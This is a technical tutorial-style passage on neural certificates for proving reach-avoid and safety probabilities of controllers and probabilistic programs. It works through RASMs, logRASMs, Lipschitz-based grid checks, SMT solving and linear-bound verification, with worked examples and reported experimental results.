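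The loop is not guaranteed to succeed, so Žikelić and colleagues set a time limit, after which the algorithm returns "unknown". This result does not establish whether the policy meets the required probability p. In the six-state system, the algorithm could return "unknown" for both p = 0.97 and p = 0.9. The reach-avoid probability is about 0.968, so no certificate exists for p = 0.97, and the loop would run until the time limit. Certificates exist for p = 0.9, but a learner that could only produce straight lines would never find one, since a nonnegative line with V(1) ≤ 1 is at most 5 at state 5. With a neural certificate, training can get stuck in a similar way, or the grid can still be too coarse when time runs out.

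### The 2023 experiments

Žikelić and colleagues published two experiments with this loop in 2023. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. In the first experiment, they trained the policies with 100 iterations of PPO and then ran the loop, with both networks trainable, for several values of p. They reported the highest p for which the check succeeded. They compared the results with the rescaled ranking supermartingales from the previous section, because no other method at the time gave reach-avoid guarantees without a deadline for such systems.

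The second experiment used policies trained with only 20 iterations of PPO. The loop ran once with the policy frozen and once with both networks trainable. The table shows the verified bounds from both experiments. A round is one pass of training and checking.

| Task | Reachability first, safety afterwards | RASM | Briefly trained policy, frozen | Briefly trained policy, trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
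| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed (7 rounds) | failed (7 rounds) |
| Two obstacles | failed | 90.4% | failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) |

The percentages are thresholds that passed the check and give little information about how often the policies fail. In the two-dimensional task, the system starts within 0.05 of the target and more than 1.1 away from the nearest unsafe state, and the noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. A sensible policy should almost never fail there, so the bound of 93.3% probably reflects the limits of the method. Badings and colleagues have since verified thresholds as high as 99.9999%, so the earlier figures are now mainly of historical interest.

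The results also seem to depend a good deal on the individual training run. On the two-dimensional system, the policy with 20 iterations of PPO ended up with a higher bound than the one with 100. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Certifying a policy and repairing one

Papers on neural certificates often conflate certification, which determines whether a given policy reaches the threshold p, with repair, which determines whether some changed version of the policy does. Badings and colleagues, for example, define their problem as verifying a given policy, but their learner also updates the policy, which they acknowledge effectively solves the problem of finding one. The guarantee then applies to the updated policy, and the original may not satisfy the specification.

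In the second experiment of Žikelić and colleagues, the loop failed on all three tasks when the policies were frozen. With trainable policies, it succeeded on two tasks but failed on the pendulum, which suggests that repair needs a reasonable starting policy. Žikelić and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning with a suitable reward is not enough to produce a policy with a guarantee, and that the loop needs to correct the policy.

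That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The paper does not report how often the briefly trained policies reached the target safely. Some may have been too poor for any certificate to exist at the thresholds tried, while others may have been good enough but the search failed to find one. Freezing the policies trained with 100 iterations of PPO would have been the more informative test of certification. The paper did not try this, so none of the successes in the table shows that the method can certify a given policy.

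Kong and colleagues also write that existing neural policies often fail certification, which leaves engineers to retrain and try again without knowing what to change, so they train the policy and the certificate together. But they also certified a fixed policy, proving a bound of 95% in continuous time for a pendulum controller that someone else had trained.

The difference matters most to a user whose policy must not change, perhaps because a regulator has approved it or because it is already running in thousands of devices. This user has to freeze the policy, and the successes of joint training are not evidence that certifying a frozen policy will work. If the answer is "unknown", the user can allow more time, use a finer grid or a larger certificate network, or accept a lower p. Simulation can help with the choice. If the policy succeeds in nearly all simulated runs, the problem is probably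 in the search for a certificate. If it succeeds less often than p from some initial state, over enough runs to rule out bad luck, there is probably no certificate for that p.

A user who accepts a changed policy has to retest it for everything else that matters, because the loss contains no term for the original reward. The repaired policy may be slower or use more energy.

### Value functions as certificates

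Reinforcement learning can also supply candidate certificates without changing the policy. The value function V^π(x) of a policy π is the expected total reward from state x, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (The superscript distinguishes the value function from the certificate V.) Many training algorithms already estimate such a function. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues proved that, under suitable rewards, the value function encodes a certificate for properties that hold with probability 1.

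In the simplest case, the system has to reach a set G and stay there. The reward is 1 for each step in G and 0 for each step outside, so the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(x)

W(x) is the expected number of steps that the system will still spend outside G, with later steps discounted. Without the discount, this number would fall by exactly 1 per step on average. Outside G the immediate reward is 0, so the expected next value of V^π is V^π(x)/γ. This is larger than V^π(x), so W still decreases with the discount, by (1/γ − 1)·V^π(x) in expectation.

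Abate and colleagues give an example with a continuous state. The system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ω(t) starts at 100, with noise ω(t) uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The state must settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. It roughly halves at each step, so it enters this range after exactly seven steps and then stays there. For γ = 0.9, W is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.22 at the start, 4.69 one step later and 0 from the seventh step on.

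The theorem covers a much larger class of properties, such as visiting two places again and again without ever entering a third. It expresses them through pairs of sets A and B, with the requirement that a system that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. The set G then consists of B and all states from which the system will never visit A or B again. The theorem has four hypotheses:

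1. The system starts in a set I of states and never leaves it.
2. From every state in I, it reaches G with probability 1.
3. The expected number of steps to G is at most some number H, the same for all states of I that are in A but not in B.
4. The reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere.

The third hypothesis keeps the decrease of W from becoming arbitrarily small, as ε does for a RASM. The second is equivalent to the property that the user wants to prove, so the theorem alone isn't enough to prove it. By the theorem, W is a valid certificate if the policy has the property and the other hypotheses hold, but proving the property still requires checking W. Abate and colleagues point out that a successful check is valid however W was obtained, even if nobody can confirm the hypotheses.

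Finding G can be difficult too, because it depends on where the system stays forever under the given policy. A second theorem avoids having to find G by rewarding visits to B and penalising visits to A outside B. It uses the constant r/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for a visit to B. But it applies the discount only in states with a reward or penalty, and how this affects learning from data is an open question.

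The tests so far have used only finite models. Abate and colleagues used a 20 × 20 maze in which a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight properties, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, and calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All the certificates for the satisfying policies passed the check, and all those for the other policies failed. The model checker PRISM confirmed the result. This supports the theorem, but a certificate adds little for a maze of this size because a model checker already gives the exact probability.

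On a continuous state space, a neural network would usually have to approximate V^π, and its errors could easily be larger than the decrease. If the system never leaves G, W falls by at least γ^(H−1) per step in expectation. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100 this is about 0.37, while W can be as large as 100, so the approximation would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent of that range. Abate and colleagues leave such experiments to future work, along with how to correct a value function that fails the check.

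The restriction to probability 1 is more serious for reach-avoid problems because it requires the system to avoid the unsafe set with probability 1, which it often does not do under random disturbances. One of the failing policies in the maze satisfied its property with probability 83%, but the theorem gives no lower bound on this probability for such a policy.

The construction may work in more cases than the theorem covers. In the six-state system, let the reward be 1 at state 0 and 0 elsewhere, and let a run stay at 0 or 5 once it gets there. For γ = 0.99, W is about 5.46 at state 1 and 100 at state 5, and it decreases in expectation at states 1 to 4. Dividing W by 5.46 gives a RASM, which proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least about 0.945. The true value is 0.968, and the bound approaches it as γ approaches 1. This calculation covers one small system, and Abate and colleagues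 prove no general result of this kind.

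## Checking a certificate with intervals and Lipschitz constants

Two of the conditions on a RASM are fairly easy to check at every state. V must be at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. To check both, the verifier can cut these sets into small boxes and bound V on each box with interval bound propagation.

The expected decrease condition is the hardest to check because it compares V(x) with the average of V over the possible next states, which depend on the policy, the dynamics and the noise. It also has to hold nearly everywhere outside the target, not just on two limited sets.

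Žikelić and colleagues bounded the average at grid points and used Lipschitz constants for the states between them. Badings and colleagues later improved this check in several ways, and this description follows their version.

### The test on the grid

The verifier covers the state space with cells, each a box around a grid point y. If the state space has d dimensions and the mesh is τ, each coordinate of a state in the cell differs from that of y by at most τ/d, so the absolute differences sum to at most τ. This sum is the distance in the 1-norm, which this section uses for all distances and Lipschitz constants.

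Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound V_low and an upper bound V_high on the values of V in each cell. The candidate passes if three things hold:

- **Initial:** V_high ≤ 1 on every cell that touches the initial set.
- **Unsafe:** V_low ≥ 1/(1 − p) on every cell that touches the unsafe set.
- **Decrease:** E[ V(f(y, π(y), ω)) ] < V_low − τK on every cell that contains a state outside the target and has V_low < 1/(1 − p).

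Here K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the dynamics and the policy. If the state changes by τ, the action changes by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V times that, which is τK.

This is enough to prove that a candidate that passes at the grid points satisfies the decrease condition everywhere. Let x be any state outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1 − p), and let y be the grid point of a cell that contains x. V_low is at most V(x), so it is also below 1/(1 − p), and the verifier has tested this cell. For every value of the disturbance, V at the state that follows x is at most τK higher than V at the state that follows y. The same holds for the averages, so

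E[ V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ E[ V(f(y, π(y), ω)) ] + τK < V_low ≤ V(x)

V therefore decreases in expectation at x. There are finitely many cells, so the smallest gap in the middle inequality is positive and serves as the ε that the theorem requires.

The original test by Žikelić and colleagues had V(y) − τ(K + L_V) on the right-hand side, using the Lipschitz constant a second time to bound the difference between V(y) and V(x). Interval bounds are usually tighter than Lipschitz bounds, so the version with V_low is slightly easier to pass.

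### Bounding the average over the noise

With the state fixed at y, the left side of the decrease test is still an average over infinitely many disturbances, so the verifier divides the set of disturbances into cells too. For each of these cells, it uses interval bound propagation again to compute an upper bound on V at the next state, then multiplies this bound by the cell's probability. The sum of these products is an upper bound on the true average.

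In most of their two-dimensional tasks, Badings and colleagues divide each of the two noise components into 12 intervals, which gives 144 cells. They use 576 cells for the task with two obstacles, which has stronger noise. If the noise is unbounded, Žikelić and colleagues first transform each component into a uniformly distributed number between 0 and 1, which is why they need the components to be independent.

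We can do the whole calculation by hand for the system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ω(t) from the previous section. Let the states be the numbers from −100 to 100 and the target the interval from −1 to 1, with no unsafe set. The noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and the candidate is V(x) = |x|. V has Lipschitz constant 1 and the closed-loop system has Lipschitz constant 0.5, so K = 0.5.

The cell from 1 to 1.5 has y = 1.25 and τ = 0.25. The next state is 0.625 + ω, which is 0.625 on average. If the noise is split into four equal cells, the largest values of ω in them are −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1, so the upper bound on the average next state is 0.65. This is below the right-hand side, 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, so the cell passes. Cells of the same width further out also pass, and 198 cells of this width cover the range from 1 to 100.

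If the first cell goes from 1 to 2 instead, then y = 1.5, τ = 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.775. The right-hand side is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the cell fails, even though the expected value of V halves from every state in it. The test is sound but not exact, and a failure may just mean that the cell is too large.

### Why high thresholds are expensive

V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than

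L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / D

where D is the smallest distance between an initial state and an unsafe state. For D = 1 and p = 0.999999, this is 999,999. No choice of network or training method can avoid this, because it follows from the definition of a RASM.

Such a large constant requires an impractically fine grid. At an initial state outside the target, V_low is at most 1. Since V is nonnegative, so is the left side of the decrease test, and the cell can pass only if τK is less than 1. If K is about a million, τ must be less than about a millionth. On a square state space with side 3, as in the two-dimensional system, a uniform grid with this mesh has about nine trillion cells.

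K is a single constant for the whole state space, but V may be steep only near the unsafe set, where it is also large and can fall a lot. The test still subtracts the same τK near the initial states, where V is about 1 and can't fall by more than that.

### Taking the logarithm

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. A logRASM is a continuous function V that can take negative values and has three properties:

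1. V(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) for every unsafe state.
3. There is an ε > 0 such that ln E[ exp V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside the target with V(x) < ln(1/(1 − p)).

If V is a logRASM, then W = exp(V) is a RASM. W is always positive, at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. By the third property, the expected next value of W is at most e^(−ε)·W(x), so W falls in expectation by at least (1 − e^(−ε))·W(x). On a compact state space, the continuous function W has a positive minimum, so this expected decrease is at least some positive constant.

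On the six-state system, V(x) = (x − 1)·ln 1.9 is the logarithm of the certificate 1.9^(x−1). V rises by 0.64 from each state to the next, while the certificate rises by 6.17 between states 4 and 5. V also satisfies the third property with the same ε, about 0.016, at all four states.

The smallest possible Lipschitz constant is now ln(1/(1 − p))/D. Each additional nine in the threshold p increases this constant by about 2.3 when D = 1, but multiplies the constant of a RASM by about ten.

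| Threshold p | Smallest L_V of a RASM, D = 1 | Smallest L_V of a logRASM, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The logarithm makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy for a given function V. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average of exp(V) is at least the average of V. For example, if V is 0 or 2 at the next state, with probability 1/2 each, its average is 1 but the logarithm of the average of exp(V) is about 1.43. From a state with V(x) = 1.2, V decreases on average, yet the third property fails. (Badings and colleagues write "easier" here, but the inequality they cite implies the opposite, and they treat the change as a disadvantage in their next sentence.) In their experience, the much lower value required on the unsafe set matters more than this disadvantage.

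### The grid test for a logRASM

Turning a logRASM back into a RASM and applying the earlier test to exp(V) would lose most of the benefit, because exp(V) is as steep as any other RASM. Its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1/(1 − p) times that of V, so K would become K′ = K/(1 − p).

Badings and colleagues avoid this by testing the logarithm directly. The initial and unsafe tests use V_high ≤ 0 and V_low ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)). The decrease test is

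ln E[ exp V(f(y, π(y), ω)) ] < V_low − τK

where K contains the Lipschitz constant of V itself.

The proof starts as before. For every disturbance, V at the state after x is at most V at the state after y plus τK. Taking exponentials turns the added τK into a factor e^(τK), which does not depend on the disturbance and can move outside the average:

E[ exp V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ e^(τK) · E[ exp V(f(y, π(y), ω)) ] < e^(τK) · e^(V_low − τK) = e^(V_low) ≤ exp V(x)

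The two factors cancel. Since there are finitely many cells, the strict inequality again leaves a positive margin, and exp(V) is a RASM by the argument above.

The gain comes from replacing a fixed margin by a relative one. Suppose that p = 0.9999, K = 20 and τ = 0.001, and consider a cell with V_low = 5, where exp(V) is at least 148.4. The logarithmic test requires the expected next value of exp(V) at the grid point to be below exp(5 − 0.02), or about 145.5, which is a margin of 2%. For the converted RASM, K′ is 200,000, so the test subtracts 200 and requires the expected value to be below −51.6. No positive function can pass that. (The paper prints 20 as the value of K′, but its results only fit K = 20.)

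To allow values up to 145.5 as well, the converted test would need a mesh of about 0.000015, which is 68 times finer in each dimension and gives about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions. The logarithmic test is easier to pass in every such comparison, because e^(−z) ≥ 1 − z and exp(V_low) is below 1/(1 − p) on every cell where the test applies.

### Tighter Lipschitz constants for networks

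The mesh also depends on how well the verifier can bound L_V and L_π. Computing a neural network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable, so Žikelić and colleagues bounded it by multiplying the constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, states the same product rule for Euclidean distance, where a layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

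Badings and colleagues show how much this product can overestimate with a network that has two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + 2h₂

If x₁ changes by 1, h₁ can change by 4 and h₂ by 1, so the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The second layer has a constant of 2 because it doubles h₂. Their product, 10, is larger than necessary because it doubles the whole change of 5, including the change of 4 in h₁, which the second layer does not double.

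**Weighted norms** correct this by weighting a change in each hidden unit according to its effect on the output. Here h₁ gets the weight 1/2 and h₂ the weight 1. A change of 1 in x₁ then counts as 4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1 = 3 in the hidden layer, and the bound is 3 × 2 = 6. An algorithm finds the best weights for a network of any depth in one pass from the output back to the input. For a network with one output, this amounts to multiplying the absolute weights along every path from an input to the output, adding up the products for each input, and taking the largest sum. The sum is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 for x₂.

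**Averaged activations** account for changes that cancel. The activation max(0, z) is the average of z and |z|. With z in its place, the two layers combine into the linear function (4x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁ + x₂. Its constant is only 2, because an increase in x₁ raises the first term and lowers the second. With |z|, the signs are lost, so the bound of 6 remains. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4.

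The successive bounds are therefore 10, 6 and 4. The bound of 4 is exact here, because when h₂ is 0 and h₁ is positive, the output is 4x₁ − x₂, which changes by 4 when x₁ changes by 1. Deeper networks require averaging over more combinations of layers, but three hidden layers have only eight, which takes a computer very little work.

Other methods can give tighter bounds but take longer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) discusses some that use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Badings and colleagues value speed because training changes the networks, so the verifier needs new constants in every round. They compared their bounds with those from LipBaB, a program that keeps improving its bound as it runs. Their method took 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.2 milliseconds after that. LipBaB's first bound took half a second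 and was 40% larger on average. It usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one, while a whole round of verification takes about 20 seconds.

The fast bounds are not very tight for some certificates. On the two-dimensional system with p = 99.9999%, the bound on L_V was about 84 on average, while LipBaB showed only that the true constant is at least 15. But any RASM for this task and threshold would need a constant of at least 870,000, so taking logarithms reduces the constant by a far larger factor than the fast bound could be overestimating it.

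Using separate Lipschitz constants for how the dynamics depend on the state and the action also lowers K. The formula L_f·(L_π + 1) uses one constant for both, even if the system reacts much more strongly to one of them. Badings and colleagues replace it with L_state + L_action·L_π. In their pendulum task, L_state is about 1.8 and L_action is about 8.4. For a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.47, this reduces the factor from about 12.3 to 5.7.

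### Refining only where it is necessary

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the most difficult cell. In the halving system above, the cells next to the target are the most difficult, because V falls by only about 0.5 there but by 50 at the far end. If each cell extends to 1.9 times its starting point, from 1 to 1.9, then to 3.61 and so on, every cell passes. Eight cells then cover the range from 1 to 100, instead of 198.

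The verifier of Badings and colleagues finds such a grid by starting with a coarse one and splitting only the cells that fail. For the two-dimensional system, it starts with a mesh of 0.01, which gives about 90,000 cells. A cell that passes never needs another test, since the result holds for all the states in it.

The size of the failure indicates how finely to split the cell. At a grid point, the decrease test would succeed with any mesh smaller than V_low minus the left-hand side of the test, divided by K. This estimate is too small because V_low also rises when the cell shrinks. The verifier therefore also computes the estimate with V(y) instead of V_low, multiplies it by 0.8 because nearby points may need a finer mesh, and uses the larger of the two results. In two dimensions, it makes the mesh at most ten times finer in each step to limit the time wasted if the candidate is wrong.

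Splitting cells can't fix a hard violation. Suppose the halving system had a worse policy that made the state grow by 5% per step. At y = 1.25, the expected next value of V would be about 1.31 no matter how small the cell was, so the candidate would have to go back to the learner.

Training with a larger safety margin can make verification easier. The margin in the decrease loss corresponds to a mesh, and a candidate with zero loss for a coarse mesh should pass on a coarse grid. But a large margin is harder to achieve in training, so Badings and colleagues start with a larger margin and reduce the corresponding mesh after each round, by 20% in the two-dimensional tasks. They dropped the penalty on Lipschitz constants that Žikelić and colleagues used in this loop, because it made no substantial difference once the bounds were tighter.

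### Results up to 99.9999%

Badings and colleagues tested their method on the three tasks of Žikelić and colleagues and on a harder version of the two-dimensional system, in which unsafe regions lie between the initial states and the target. They trained each policy for 100,000 steps with PPO, which took less than 30 seconds. They then ran the loop for seven thresholds from 80% to 99.9999%, with ten random seeds each and a limit of 30 minutes per run. They counted a threshold as failed if three or more runs did not finish in time.

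The experiment compared four versions of the loop. One had both logRASMs and the tighter Lipschitz constants, two had one of these improvements each, and the baseline had neither. The baseline was a new implementation of the earlier method, and its results were generally competitive with the original ones. The table gives the highest threshold that each version verified and the average time this took.

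| Task | Both improvements | Only logRASMs | Only tighter constants | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 99.9999% (42 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9% (699 s) |
| Same system, harder layout | 99.9999% (175 s) | 99% (668 s) | none | none |
| Pendulum | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 90% (191 s) | 80% (721 s) |
| Two obstacles | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99% (391 s) | 80% (252 s) |

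The loop succeeded for all 28 combinations of task and threshold with both improvements, for 25 with only logRASMs, for 12 with only the tighter constants, and for 7 with neither. LogRASMs helped more than the tighter constants, but on the harder layout the loop needed both to get beyond 99%.

The time also depends much less on the threshold than before. On the two-dimensional system, the full method took about as long for a threshold of 99.9999% as for 80%. At 99.9999%, the values of the logRASMs stayed between −20 and 75, whereas a RASM must reach at least a million.

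On tasks where a sensible policy should almost never fail, such as the two-dimensional system, the new bounds are probably much closer to the true probability than the earlier ones. The experiments do not show how close they are when the true probability is, say, 97%.

More dimensions are a greater obstacle than more nines. There were two tasks with three-dimensional states:

- **Triple integrator.** This is an extended version of the two-dimensional system. The full method verified 99.9999% in 454 seconds on average. With only logRASMs this took 1,197 seconds, and the baseline failed at every threshold from 90% upwards.
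- **Planar robot.** The full method verified 99.99% in 400 seconds on average but failed at 99.9999%. The other three versions failed at every threshold.

The only four-dimensional task was a drone. The loop verified thresholds up to 99.99% for only 5 of the 10 seeds within 90 minutes, three times the limit for the smaller tasks. This would count as a failure by the rule for those tasks, and Badings and colleagues describe the drone experiments as preliminary. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of cells. The grid starts with about 1.3 million, even though the initial mesh is six times coarser than in two dimensions and the state space is only 1 wide in each direction.

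A verifier can also check the decrease condition without Lipschitz constants by bounding the whole inequality over each cell. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, describes a general tool that does this and likewise splits the regions where its bounds are too loose.

### What the results mean for a given policy

The 99.9999% guarantee applies to the policies as they were after the loop, since the learner updated them along with the certificates. The PPO training before the loop also penalized policies with a Lipschitz constant above 10, which makes these policies easier to verify than those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

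In a further experiment without this penalty, Badings and colleagues took policies trained with four other standard reinforcement learning algorithms for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps, and ran the loop with a threshold of 99.9999%. It succeeded for most of them, but no single choice of training parameters worked for every policy. With one choice, the loop failed for 5 of the 12 pendulum policies. Another choice worked for all 12 but failed for 4 policies, all trained for a million steps, on the harder layout and the task with two obstacles. Policies trained for longer also tended to take slightly more time to verify.

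This is good evidence that the loop can start from many different policies. But none of the experiments kept the policy fixed, so it is still unknown how often this check can certify a finished policy at such high thresholds. *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025) provides code and ready-made software containers as a starting point for testing this.

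## Checking a certificate with SMT solvers and linear bounds

The grid test can reject a valid certificate because its bounds are loose. An SMT solver avoids this by using the exact formula of the certificate network to search for violations.

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to bound the probability that a system ever enters an unsafe set U. Its certificate V is a stochastic barrier function in Prajna's scaling, so V is at least 1 on U and never rises in expectation outside U. The probability of reaching U from x is therefore at most V(x).

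Their proof amounts to an induction. Let P(k, x) be the probability of reaching U from x within k steps. P(0, x) is 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most V(x). Now suppose P(k, x) is at most V(x) everywhere. Outside U, P(k + 1, x) is the average of P(k, ·) over the next states. This is at most the average of V over those states, which is at most V(x). The argument doesn't require continuous dynamics or a bounded state space, so it covers computer programs, where an if-statement can make the next state jump.

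### From conditions to a formula

The certificate proves an upper bound q on the probability of reaching U unless some state x satisfies at least one of these lines:

- x ∈ U and V(x) < 1
- x ∉ U and E[ V(next state) ] > V(x)
- x ∈ X₀ and V(x) ≥ q

The solver, Z3, receives the three lines joined by "or". If it returns "unsatisfiable", none of the infinitely many states violates a condition, so the bound q holds from every initial state. Otherwise, Z3 returns a violating state, which the learner adds to its training points. A binary search between 0 and 1 finds a suitable q.

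One of the test programs, repulse100, is small enough to check by hand. A robot on a line starts at 10 and moves down by 2 or up by 1, each with probability 1/2. It stops once it is below 0, and positions above 100 are unsafe. Take a certificate with a single neuron, V(x) = max(0, x + 1)/101. It is at least 1 on the unsafe set and gives the bound 11/101, or about 0.109, at the start. After multiplication by 101, a violation of the second condition is an x between 0 and 100 with

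½·max(0, x − 1) + ½·max(0, x + 2) > max(0, x + 1)

A ReLU neuron h = max(0, z) enters the formula as two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. Here only the first neuron can be in either case. If x ≥ 1, the inequality becomes x + ½ > x + 1, which is false. If x is between 0 and 1, it becomes ½x + 1 > x + 1, which is true only for negative x. Neither case has a solution, so the condition holds at every state.

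The candidate max(0, x − 5)/95 would give a better bound of 0.053, but it is not valid because at x = 5 its expected value rises from 0 to 1/190 after one step. The condition fails at every state between 4 and 6, so the solver could return any of them. Near 4 and 6 the violation is tiny, so a counterexample there is correct but can be of little use for training.

Each neuron doubles the number of possible cases, although a good solver rules out many of them early. The formula contains one copy of V for the current state and one for each outcome of the noise, which makes three copies for repulse100. A neural policy would add its own neurons to the formula, which would mean 256 more for the policies of Žikelić and colleagues.

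### Writing down the expected value

The expected value is a weighted sum if the noise has finitely many outcomes, as above, and an integral if the noise is continuous. For the integral, Abate, Edwards and colleagues use the inference algorithm of the tool PSI, which derives an exact formula where it can. For example, for the neuron max(0, x + ω) with ω uniform between −1 and 1, the expected value is 0 for x below −1, (x + 1)²/4 for x between −1 and 1, and x for x above 1. Because of the square, the check needs nonlinear arithmetic, which is considerably harder for a solver than linear arithmetic.

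Gaussian noise leads to exponentials and the normal distribution function, which polynomial arithmetic can't express. One can divide the noise into cells and use an upper bound on each, as in the grid test, but this makes the check inexact.

### Termination proofs and bounds for small programs

This line of work began with programs rather than controllers. In *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2021) trained a network as a ranking supermartingale on recorded runs of programs that draw random numbers, whereas earlier methods had computed ranking supermartingales directly from the code. They then checked the network against the source code with an SMT solver and used each counterexample to generate new runs for training. A successful check proved that the program stops after a finite number of steps on average.

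The 2026 paper extends the approach to bounds on probabilities. Its 17 benchmarks are small programs without neural policies. Some model a computation on unreliable hardware, and others model a robot that may stray into a dangerous area. The certificates have either a single hidden layer of one to four neurons, or a layer of three neurons followed by a layer of one. The comparison method computes linear certificates with Farkas' lemma, which turns a linear condition on all states into a linear program.

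Four programs had no linear certificate, but neural certificates gave bounds between 0.04 and 0.12 for them. The neural bounds were clearly better for six programs and slightly worse for the other seven, where the network had only one neuron. The linear method always took less than half a second. Training and checking a neural certificate took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes, and usually succeeded in at least eight of ten runs.

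Abate and colleagues print the code of four benchmarks, which is enough to calculate how tight the bounds are. The neural bounds in the table come from the version of the method that trains with the exact expected value.

| Program | True probability of failure | Linear certificate | Neural certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty loop | 0.018 | 0.0181 | 0.0184 |
| faulty concave | 0.118 | 0.1819 | 0.1356 |
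| cliff crossing | below 0.000000002 | 0.4546 | 0.0591 |
| repulse100 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0991 | 0.0268 |

(The printed code of faulty loop starts its counter at 0, but then the true probability would be 0.0198, which is above both bounds. The results fit a start at 1.)

The neural certificates improve a lot on the linear ones in the last two rows, but their bounds are still far too high. On repulse100 the true probability grows by a factor of about 1.618 with each unit of distance. A sum of three ReLU neurons can't follow that curve closely, so the bound stays loose even when the check is exact. Adding a second neuron to the certificate above gives (max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 10))/191, which is also valid and lowers the bound from 0.109 to 0.058. The function φ^(x − 100), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, would by itself give a bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

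### Linear bounds on each region

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, say that SMT and related exact checks are limited to networks with 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers. Their method avoids the case analysis in these checks by bounding the network above and below with linear functions on each region of the state space.

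For a neuron max(0, z) whose input lies between l and u, there are three possibilities. If l ≥ 0 the neuron equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it equals 0. Otherwise it lies between the lines

0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The CROWN algorithm combines such lines through all the layers. In the small network from the first section, with a = max(0, x), b = max(0, 2x − 1) and output a − b, the input of b ranges from −1 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The lines therefore bound b between 0 and x. Since a equals x, the output also lies between 0 and x, which is tighter than the interval bound of −1 to 1. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 makes the bounds exact, because each neuron is linear on each half.

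Linear bounds also bound the current and next values of the certificate in terms of the same state. In the halving system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ω(t) with V(x) = |x|, the grid test failed on the cell from 1 to 2. For x between 1 and 100, V(x) is x and V at the next state is 0.5x + ω, which averages 0.5x. The expected change is therefore −0.5x, which is at most −0.5 over the whole range, so a single region is enough where the uniform grid needed 198 cells.

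In general, Mathiesen and colleagues also divide the noise into cells and bound the next value by a function linear in the state and the noise. The average of this function over a noise cell depends only on the cell's probability and the mean of the noise within it, both of which have simple formulas for common distributions. Subtracting the lower bound on the current value leaves a linear function of the state, and a linear program finds its maximum on the region.

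The method is a branch-and-bound search that starts with a few large regions. It discards those that can't contain the worst value and halves each of the others along the dimension that loosens the bounds most. The search ends when it has proved the condition or when the upper and lower bounds on the worst value are close enough.

The certificate may rise by up to β per step in expectation. If it is at most γ on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − γ − βH. A looser check therefore gives a larger β and a weaker guarantee instead of failing outright. The experiments compared certificates with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to polynomial barrier functions, over a horizon of ten steps.

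| System | Best polynomial bound on safety | Neural bound on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two dimensions | 0.99976 | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial, two dimensions | 0.681 | 0.992 |
| Car, three dimensions | 0 or no result | 0.870 |

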